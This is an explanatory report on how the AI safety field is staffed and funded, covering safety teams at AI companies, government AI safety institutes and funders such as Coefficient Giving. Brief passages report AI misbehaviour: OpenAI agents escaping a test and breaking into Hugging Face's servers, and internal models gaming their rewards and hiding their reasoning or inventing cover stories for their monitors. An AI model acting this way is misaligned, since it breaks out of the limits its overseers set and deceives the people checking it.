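The proceedings, published by IASEAI in July 2026, list 58 papers. They include tests of whether advanced models can act stealthily, as well as studies of biased content, AI companies' environmental promises and legal protections under the EU's AI Act. Roytburg and Miller, whose own paper is in the proceedings, praised the conference but noticed that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They recommended joint tracks, with technical and social scientists as co-authors and reviewers from both sides.

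Researchers who attend the same conference can still differ over methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, recruited mainly through IASEAI, and interviewed 17. Researchers from all backgrounds agreed that studies of people could provide valuable evidence. They said that a lack of time, money and access to participants held them back, and some mentioned pressure from mentors and institutions. But technical researchers valued such studies less than others did and collaborated across disciplines less often. The division is probably wider among researchers who would never attend a mixed conference.

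Navaie has proposed a code of eight principles that conferences, funders and laboratories could apply to safety research. Reviewers would score a paper against each principle on a three-level scale. Four levels of disclosure would let authors withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details. The code would help people who do not know the authors check their claims, but it would not certify that a model is safe.

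The pilot found no independent verification in ten alignment papers. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations properly, but only one met the transparency standard. Authors were therefore willing to admit weaknesses, but seldom gave outsiders what they needed to find others. Navaie has planned a larger study, with a second person to check the coding, that could show how common this is.

A laboratory that adopted the code alone would bear extra costs and expose more of its mistakes than its competitors, so Navaie looks to institutions that could make many researchers adopt it together. Conferences could require it only of people who submit papers. Funders could also require it of people who publish on forums, much as Krueger had suggested, but many of the field's funders belong to the same network whose work the code would let outsiders check.

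## Safety teams inside AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models now do a large share of AI safety research. Only their staff can read the research they don't publish, unlike forum posts, which are open to anyone. The companies also offer a separate way into the field. Courses and fellowships mostly look for people who already worry about AI, but a company can hire an engineer to make training faster and later give that engineer a safety problem, so some people first meet the field's ideas at work.

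Pay and computing power attract researchers to AI companies. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips. David Krueger, who had urged safety researchers to publish at conferences, said many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. But access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

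People who join these teams may also have less freedom than they expect. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that people there could still pursue research with no commercial use as the business grew, but he thought that would be harder now.

### Research jobs and product jobs

In interviews in late 2025, MATS Research found two kinds of technical safety job at the leading companies. Researchers test new ideas for making models safer. Implementation staff build those ideas into products, and they have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

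An invented example shows why the second job is hard. A filter receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. It blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones. That means it blocks 950 dangerous requests and 19,980 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless requests for every dangerous one. If an engineer cuts the share of harmless requests blocked to 0.1%, the filter blocks 999 of them, or about one for every dangerous request. That improvement could determine whether the company uses the filter at all, and to make it, the engineer needs to know the product's code far better than the literature on AI risk.

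Companies fill these implementation jobs largely from their existing engineers, who already know the systems and standards. Someone from an outside fellowship has a better chance at a research job, particularly with a specialty such as testing language models or a strong commitment to the mission. The implementation staff may therefore include many of the people with the least connection to the field, since companies could hire them without asking their views on extinction. Surveys of course graduates and fellows would miss them. Nobody has published a count, and only some of MATS Research's interviewees worked at companies.

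Newcomers in either job have usually worked on someone else's ideas. In 2024, safety teams at the big companies told MATS they mainly wanted to hire "Iterators", who run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. By late 2025, most of the technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experiments.

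The interviewees also expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Experienced engineers notice design flaws in AI-written code that juniors often accept. If that forecast is right, companies will become easier to enter for engineers with long experience in ordinary software and harder for recent graduates. The forecast may be wrong, and MATS Research had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up when a reader asked.

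### Who leads the teams

Among AI companies, OpenAI has reorganized its safety work most visibly. In July 2026 it put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which drew on an account in Wired. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and run safety systems since 2024, left. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. Glaese was the lead author of DeepMind's 2022 paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules, and Jain studied the reliability of machine learning for a doctorate at MIT. Neither career shows an obvious tie to the founding network.

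The merger has a sensible purpose, since safety researchers who sit beside the people training a model can change the training instead of only finding faults in the finished product. But when the two groups disagree, they now take the dispute to someone responsible for both.

A month later, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had done so at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, senior staff handle areas such as biological and cyber risk separately, and OpenAI adds that they all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the mix of people did not change. If the Financial Times is right, the change matters mainly for risks that span several areas, such as a model that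 can both break into computers and improve itself. Jain would then have to make sure that somebody studied the combination.

Several other people left OpenAI that year:

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Departure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | Left in July |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Safety research | OpenAI fired them and cited their handling of sensitive information |
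| David Robinson | Led the safety team's transparency work | Resigned and criticized the company's culture in October |

Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. OpenAI lost a good deal of experience through these departures. Determining whether its remaining safety staff are more or less likely to be outsiders would take a list of everyone on the teams before and after.

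At Anthropic, the founding network still supplies some of the leadership. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, worked at MIRI before joining.

Google DeepMind is harder to classify. In 2024 it put Anca Dragan, a robotics professor at Berkeley, in charge of AI safety and alignment. She already had ties to the field, having co-authored *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one of the papers showing that a recipient of Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants was already connected to it too. Late in 2025, DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks had partly attributed that subject's popularity to Anthropic, so DeepMind's decision is a small sign that the companies do not all follow one another.

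The size of a company's safety team depends heavily on who is included. In August 2024 Rohin Shah, who helped lead DeepMind's work on the safety of highly capable AI, wrote that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible for that work. His range left out colleagues who worked on the safety of existing products. A company that wants to look careful can raise its total by including every engineer who has tuned a filter, while a critic can reach a smaller one by including only people who study loss of control.

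### Deadlines, reviewers and secrets

Companies bring habits to safety work that the founding network mostly lacked, such as shared benchmarks, code that colleagues can maintain, and product deadlines. Robinson, a safety leader who quit OpenAI, objected to the deadlines. He thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he blamed the culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

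Trial and error works well for most software because users find the faults in a released app and engineers repair them the same week. But nuclear engineers cannot plan to learn from a meltdown. Someone could agree with Robinson about OpenAI's habits and still think that most AI failures will be repairable. Some readers asked how much money departing employees had made from their shares. That is a fair question about motive, but Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and knew the pace first-hand.

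Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their rules from about 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than quality. The employee said this review influenced which projects people started, since few want to spend months on a paper they may never release. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

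Selective internal review can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers finish ten studies with reassuring results and ten with worrying ones, and the company's reviewers clear nine of the reassuring studies and three of the worrying ones. Three-quarters of the published studies are then reassuring, although only half of the completed ones were. Accounts from one or two anonymous former employees cannot establish how lopsided the real process is. Conference referees cannot correct for the selection because they never see the papers the company holds back.

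Safety concerns, as well as commercial caution, led to secrecy. While OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research, Dario Amodei, then a leader there, pushed for reviews of "information hazards", meaning findings that could do harm if they spread. He also kept much of his team's code and many of its chat channels private. These details come from a report in The Information, which 凤凰网 translated in *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). A safety researcher and a publicist may therefore want to withhold the same paper for different reasons. Results that would embarrass the company but not help an attacker can show which motive is at work, since only the publicist has a reason to withhold them.

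The firings of October 2026 concerned talking to outsiders as well as publishing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in the nonprofit to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three fired researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

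Achiam did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Without knowing that, outsiders can't judge who is right. The researchers' other fear, that colleagues will now speak less freely, could come true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because the colleagues don't know exactly what they are allowed to disclose either.

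The three had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent monitors inside. OpenAI announced the first of these monitors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models and safeguards on site, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This does more to open OpenAI to scrutiny from the AI safety field than to make the field less insular. METR already had close ties to the AI companies, and an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to soften criticism. The rules include a cooling-off period, which could reduce that incentive.

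### Whether the worry spreads to other staff

Safety staff might also change the people around them. On November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Sources described models that game their rewards during training and hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

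Mills had more than two dozen sources, enough to establish that the argument is happening but too few to show what share of the staff at two large companies holds each view. Worried employees also have more reason to call a reporter. The article doesn't make clear how many of the sources work on safety. If most do, it shows mainly that safety researchers are worried, which is expected given their job. If most are ordinary engineers, the worry has spread beyond safety staff, though perhaps because the engineers saw the models misbehave and not because a safety colleague persuaded them. A staff survey that asked people what their job was, when they became worried and why would do much to settle this.

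A named researcher's account provides better evidence. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in mid-2023 when an early project on reasoning models began to work. He and a colleague stayed at the office thinking about machines smarter than people and how to alert others. He now calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He describes his alarm as a reaction to the result, although by 2023 someone at OpenAI would have had years to absorb the safety team's arguments.

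An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Yet several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. According to these employees, many staff now share the safety teams' worries but cannot act on them.

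According to The Information, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach AGI. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI. An executive could conclude from this either that safety staff once had real power or that they raised a false alarm.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic is the hardest company to place inside or outside the founding network. Its leaders came from OpenAI, it sells one of the world's most successful AI products, and two of its founders deny belonging to the movement that their critics say they represent.

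Much of what is public about the ties between Anthropic's founders and effective altruism (EA) comes from a New York Times investigation, which Shultz (2026) summarizes with open hostility in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. In 2008, Dario Amodei became involved with GiveWell, which recommends charities by their expected results. In a 2010 post on its blog, he compared giving $10,000 to a group fighting tuberculosis in adults with giving it to a group vaccinating children, and suggested that an adult's death might be two or three times as bad as an infant's. He became a close friend of Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder who later led Open Philanthropy. Amodei's sister Daniela, another Anthropic founder, married Karnofsky, and their 2017 wedding website described both as "excited about effective altruism." Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Other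 future founders reportedly took a strong interest in EA while sharing a house in San Francisco.

In 2023 Dario Amodei said he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it." In 2025 Daniela Amodei said she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated.

Shultz thinks Dario and Daniela Amodei are hiding their beliefs. He points out that Anthropic encourages new employees to pledge some of their shares to charity, and that some staff reportedly plan to give to EA-oriented groups. A defender could reply that Dario's statement is consistent with everything in the record, since a person can agree with many of a movement's ideas without joining it. He may also have had some of the ideas first. 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026) reports that friends from his student days at Caltech, in the early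 2000s, remember him asking how many chickens' lives equal one human life. Daniela's answer is harder to defend. People drop labels over eight years, but few who are married to a founder of such a movement could know as little about it as she implied.

Their distancing from EA is poor evidence about their beliefs, because they had good reasons for it whatever they believed. Bankman-Fried's fraud had made EA an embarrassment by 2023. The political danger came later: in September 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". That effort can't explain what he said in 2023, but it gives him little reason to take it back.

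The social ties are much better documented than the beliefs, and they matter for hiring and trust even if everyone involved has given up the label. The columnist d’Ancona (2026) goes further in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, and an investor told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The Axios report counts somewhat against the comparison to a cult, because employees complained to journalists that the company's leaders were out of touch, which cult members do not usually do. However, they complained anonymously, which makes this weaker evidence.

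Formal control of Anthropic depends on who sits on its board and its trust, which can't be determined from a wedding website. But The Information's report describes one disagreement between people inside and outside Amodei's circle in which Amodei prevailed. At a private meeting with investors and advisers in 2026, a director proposed a campaign to improve AI's image by advertising its promise in areas such as drug discovery, much as Microsoft and Facebook had once promoted themselves. Amodei refused immediately, on the grounds that the question this time was closer to one of human survival. The campaign never ran. During the World Cup that summer, Anthropic showed a television commercial that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones.

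Investors also complained that he ignored experienced technology executives, even about serious threats to the company. This is insularity in the ordinary sense, and it would be just as much of a problem if he had no connection to effective altruism.

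## Staffing government AI safety institutes

The founders of an AI company can hire people they already trust, but a government AI safety institute has to hire under civil service rules, and politicians can change its purpose or replace its leaders. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical bodies with no power to regulate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute cannot make a company hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. It therefore needs staff who can talk to OpenAI's engineers as equals but have no obligations to OpenAI, and few people meet both requirements.

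### How civil service rules sort candidates

British law requires departments to fill civil service jobs on merit after fair and open competition, although the Civil Service Commission allows some exceptions. In January 2024, WiredGov carried the UK institute's vacancies for research engineers and scientists, who had to apply through the ordinary Civil Service Jobs website. A stranger has a better chance this way than with a nonprofit that asks its friends for names, but other rules also affect who gets in:

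| Rule | Easier for | Harder for |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised posts with set criteria | Academics and engineers with a record to show | People whose best evidence is a friend's recommendation |
| Pay limits | Career officials, and people who want the job for its purpose | Staff at AI companies |
| Security clearance | Officials who already have it | Researchers from abroad |
| Secondments | Academics and nonprofit staff, who can go back to their old jobs | Company staff, whom the main US scheme excludes |
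| Conflict-of-interest rules | Officials and most academics | People with shares in an AI company |
| Ministers' priorities | People with the expertise or politics a minister wants | People with ties to a minister's opponents |

Pay limits probably help the founding network. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised research jobs at up to £145,000, about half of it a special allowance for technical staff. The main US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, far less than Anthropic pays its residents. An engineer with no strong views on AI risk will usually stay in industry, but one who fears a catastrophe has a reason to accept less. The limit therefore works somewhat like the low stipends that Kidd cited as a safeguard at MATS. The UK institute also says on its careers page that "mission-first owners" thrive there. Pay limits also favor career officials, who may not have to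 take a pay cut.

The main US secondment scheme is based on the same 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress. Federal agencies can use the scheme to borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, including AI safety nonprofits with EA-linked donors, but not from companies such as Google.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover financial ties better than friendships. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a former OpenAI engineer must sell any OpenAI shares or stay out of decisions about the company. But the engineer does not have to declare that they share a company founder's beliefs about AI.

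### The UK institute from 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

By June 2026, the renamed AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. An advertisement for its director listed a total staff of about 200. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four staff members trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, then turning to a custom algorithm when it refused.

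The institute reports that its technical staff have worked in companies, universities and nonprofits, but not how many came from each. Its named leaders are easier to classify, so the table groups nine of them by their main employer just before they joined the taskforce or the institute. It does the same for the seven people who led the US institute in April 2024.

| Previous employer | UK leaders, 2023–2026 | US leaders, April 2024 |
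|---|---|---|
| Government | 4: Ollie Ilott, Adam Beaumont, Henry de Zoete, Nate Burnikell | 4: Elizabeth Kelly, Elham Tabassi, Mara Campbell, Mark Latonero |
| AI company | 2: Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving | 0 |
| University | 2: Yarin Gal, Chris Summerfield | 2: Adam Russell, Rob Reich |
| Other | 1: Ian Hogarth, investor | 1: Paul Christiano, safety nonprofit |

(Summerfield had also worked at Google DeepMind, so he could reasonably move up a row.)

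Former officials were the largest group in both countries. In Britain, they mostly managed the organization while people from companies and universities led the research. Ollie Ilott, the founding director, had worked on Brexit and in the prime minister's office, and Nate Burnikell had worked on a scheme to house Ukrainian refugees, according to their government biographies. Both had also served on the government's COVID taskforce. Neither biography shows an earlier tie to EA or the rationalists.

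Someone's previous employer is weak evidence of whether they belonged to the founding network, however. At least two of the nine had clear connections to it. Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote *AI Safety via Debate* in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei. Leung, its chief technology officer, helped found a center for AI governance at Nick Bostrom's Oxford institute before leading a governance team at OpenAI. They were a small share of the nine, but they held two of the most important technical jobs. Tech Nation's *Research Director*, a 2025 job listing, described a role working with Irving and Leung on strategy for the whole organization. The person hired could also propose new research teams of their own, so an experienced outsider could have gained some influence over the agenda.

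Different people now hold most of these jobs. Ilott moved in August 2025 to a more senior post that still covers the institute. Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, temporarily replaced him that autumn. In August 2026 de Zoete became director and Burnikell became chief strategy officer, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI and helped set up the institute, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had also founded a company that helped people save on household bills.

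Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's web pages were inconsistent in 2026 about whether Irving was still chief scientist.

Even after the departures, the institute has a formal check on officials' control of its research. Its advertisement for a director describes the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders, jointly responsible for strategy. An official serving as director should therefore not be able simply to overrule a scientist serving as chief research officer.

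### Paul Christiano and the US institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of measurement scientists. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy at the White House, became director, and Elham Tabassi, a longtime NIST engineer, became chief technology officer.

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign because the institute was about to appoint Paul Christiano. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center. Staff reportedly feared that his well-known ties to EA and his association with longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also objected to the hiring process. One source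 said that officials had rushed him through it without telling anyone, and the choice reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already complained about process at NIST, which was planning research grants for the new institute without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with links to EA.

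Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment. Biden's executive order required NIST to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" to do that. He also thought people should welcome fast hiring because the order set tight deadlines. But he understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks, and he said Raimondo should reconsider an appointment if it would drive out the agency's best people.

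VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not say that they worked at NIST, so it is hard to know how many employees objected. Raimondo appointed Christiano in April anyway, and no public report names anyone who resigned over the appointment.

The objection to Paul Christiano's beliefs was weaker than the objection to how he was appointed. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* lists his duties as designing and conducting tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that threaten national security. He had already started the project that became METR, and hardly anyone else had comparable experience. Another scientist can check whether a model helps someone make a weapon without sharing the tester's views about people in the distant future. An open competition might well have led to the same appointment, and it would have given critics much less to complain about.

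Christiano was the only one of the institute's seven leaders who came from a founding-network organization. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names four other appointees, including Reich, a Stanford political theorist who had written a book criticizing the power of big philanthropy.

### The US center under Trump

New agencies are easy to cut. Fortune (2025) reported in February that most of the US AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation, which left them exposed to the new administration's layoffs. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

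The center then went through two heads in three months. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Accounts of the change differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Burns was still being inducted when the department changed its mind. The Washington Post, cited by MeriTalk, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked at Anthropic.

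Anthropic had recently refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defense secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of a dispute between his former employer and the government. Christiano's critics, by contrast, worried about what he believed.

Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, NIST's director and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head and still held the post in November. By then the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

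Christiano has outlasted every director, though in a reduced role. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board, and described him as a senior technical adviser at the US center. He will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. This strict rule addresses the worry that an OpenAI board member might go easy on OpenAI or hard on its competitors, but it also prevents the center's best-known expert on model testing from helping with its evaluations.

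### Brussels and Singapore

The European Commission built its AI Office out of an existing directorate and in 2024 kept its head, the career official Lucilla Sioli, in charge. The office has a unit for AI safety, but it also regulates AI across the European Union. The AI Act lets it demand information from the companies that make general-purpose models, so it depends less on staff those companies like and more on lawyers and officials who can enforce rules. It still needs engineers, because lawyers can't judge the quality of a company's test results.

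In 2024, Singapore designated an existing research center, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The center had received $37 million in setup funding in 2022, before most governments had thought about such institutes, so its core staff were academics who had not been recruited for their views on extinction. The drawback is that designating an existing center doesn't give its researchers new skills. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell whether the center had become comparable to the British and American institutes.

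### Whether new staff or new governments changed the work

In Britain, politicians changed the institute's secondary topics more than its main ones. In February 2025, the Labour government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to study weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That autumn, Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted Beaumont's arrival from GCHQ as a further step away from safety. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* similarly described the appointment as cementing a focus on national security.

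Yet the institute's research areas in June 2026 still included alignment, control, and whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade human control. The Alignment Project opened for applications five months after the name change. On November 29, 2026, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham told the committee that humans must stay in control of the technology and called for independent experts to check AI companies' work, perhaps from inside the companies.

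This was the founding network's main worry, and two men from government were now raising it with a Labour prime minister. The worry had lasted through a change of governing party, a change in the institute's name and three directors. The scientists the institute recruited may have persuaded its managers, or events may have persuaded everybody. Burnham said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people at the AI companies had told him the government needed to act. Minutes showing how the institute set its priorities before and after each change of leader would help distinguish between the two explanations, but it has not published any.

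Researchers who study discrimination are outsiders too, and ministers gave them less reason to apply by dropping bias as a subject. The institute kept some related topics, including how AI might influence people's views, so a psychologist could still find work there. But dropping bias made the institute's idea of safety more like the founding network's in this one respect, even though the ministers' stated reasons were about security.

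American politicians changed more about their center, CAISI, though its basic work continued under both presidents. It still tested models for abilities that threaten national security, and Christiano served under both. But in June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). That report is unsigned, but an Associated Press story carried by ABC News confirms that publication stopped and that Congress began asking why in August.

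The decision had critics in Trump's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that more research from the center's experts would help American companies compete. The letter cites the center's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found shortcomings and risks. A company that builds its own tests can learn from an evaluation of a competitor only if the evaluation is published rather than classified.

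In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at the center would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings that technology companies disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center could gain influence and still be unable to publish unfavorable findings.

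Politicians have therefore changed the US center's work more than recruitment has, and they have also controlled much of the recruitment. Raimondo reportedly chose Christiano herself, and the next administration dropped Burns within days. Neither decision seems to have depended on what NIST's own scientists wanted.

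## Who funds the field

Politicians could redirect the US center because the government pays for it. Most AI safety nonprofits depend on private donors. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff choose the grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Coefficient Giving's share of the money

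Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, makes a higher estimate for 2025, $400 million, from the foundation's public list of grants. The foundation's own total doesn't mention AI policy, which may explain some of the difference. The digest also covers ten other funders:

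| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
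| Five smaller funders | $19 million | $30 million or more |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the 2025 total, based on either the digest's figure for its giving or its own. In 2026 its share should fall to about 56% even as its giving more than doubles, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing faster. These numbers are rough, partly because some money is counted twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants. Longview's 2026 figure is estimated by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports other causes, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that most of its money went to AI.

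The 70% is a share of what these 11 funders gave, not of all spending on AI safety. The British and American government institutes together have about $95 million a year, a little over a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025, though governments also pay for academic research.

Companies are harder to compare because they don't publish comparable safety budgets. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. Employing 100 such researchers at $2 million each would cost a company $200 million a year. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research came to $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The companies could also spend far more. Anthropic raised over $80 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026,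 according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). That is more than 200 times Coefficient Giving's AI total for 2025. The foundation therefore has great power over nonprofits but much less over the companies they study.

### What MATS would lose

MATS shows what this power looks like for one nonprofit. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists its cash donations, which came to $20.9 million in 2025:

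| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, through two intermediaries | $15,453,260 | 74.0% |
| Good Ventures | $4,558,450 | 21.8% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $450,000 | 2.2% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $289,000 | 1.4% |
| Everyone else | $140,694 | 0.7% |

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together gave 95.8%, up from about 65% of a much smaller total in 2024. The other donors gave $2.2 million that year and $0.9 million in 2025, so MATS became more dependent as it grew. (The rise may be smaller than it looks. The Berkeley initiative used to handle MATS's money, and some of the $1.5 million it passed to MATS in 2024 could have come from earlier donors.)

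Without those two funders, MATS would have received about $880,000. At its current stipend, that would pay roughly 50 fellows for 12 weeks, with nothing left for housing, computing, offices or staff. MATS was supporting 200 fellows a year when its director, Kidd, appealed for more donors, while describing the program as well funded by Coefficient Giving. Replacing the missing $20 million would have taken a third of the money Longview moved in 2025, or more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund moved. If Longview keeps up its pace from the first half of 2026, it will move nearly six times as much that year as in 2025, which would make the money easier to replace.

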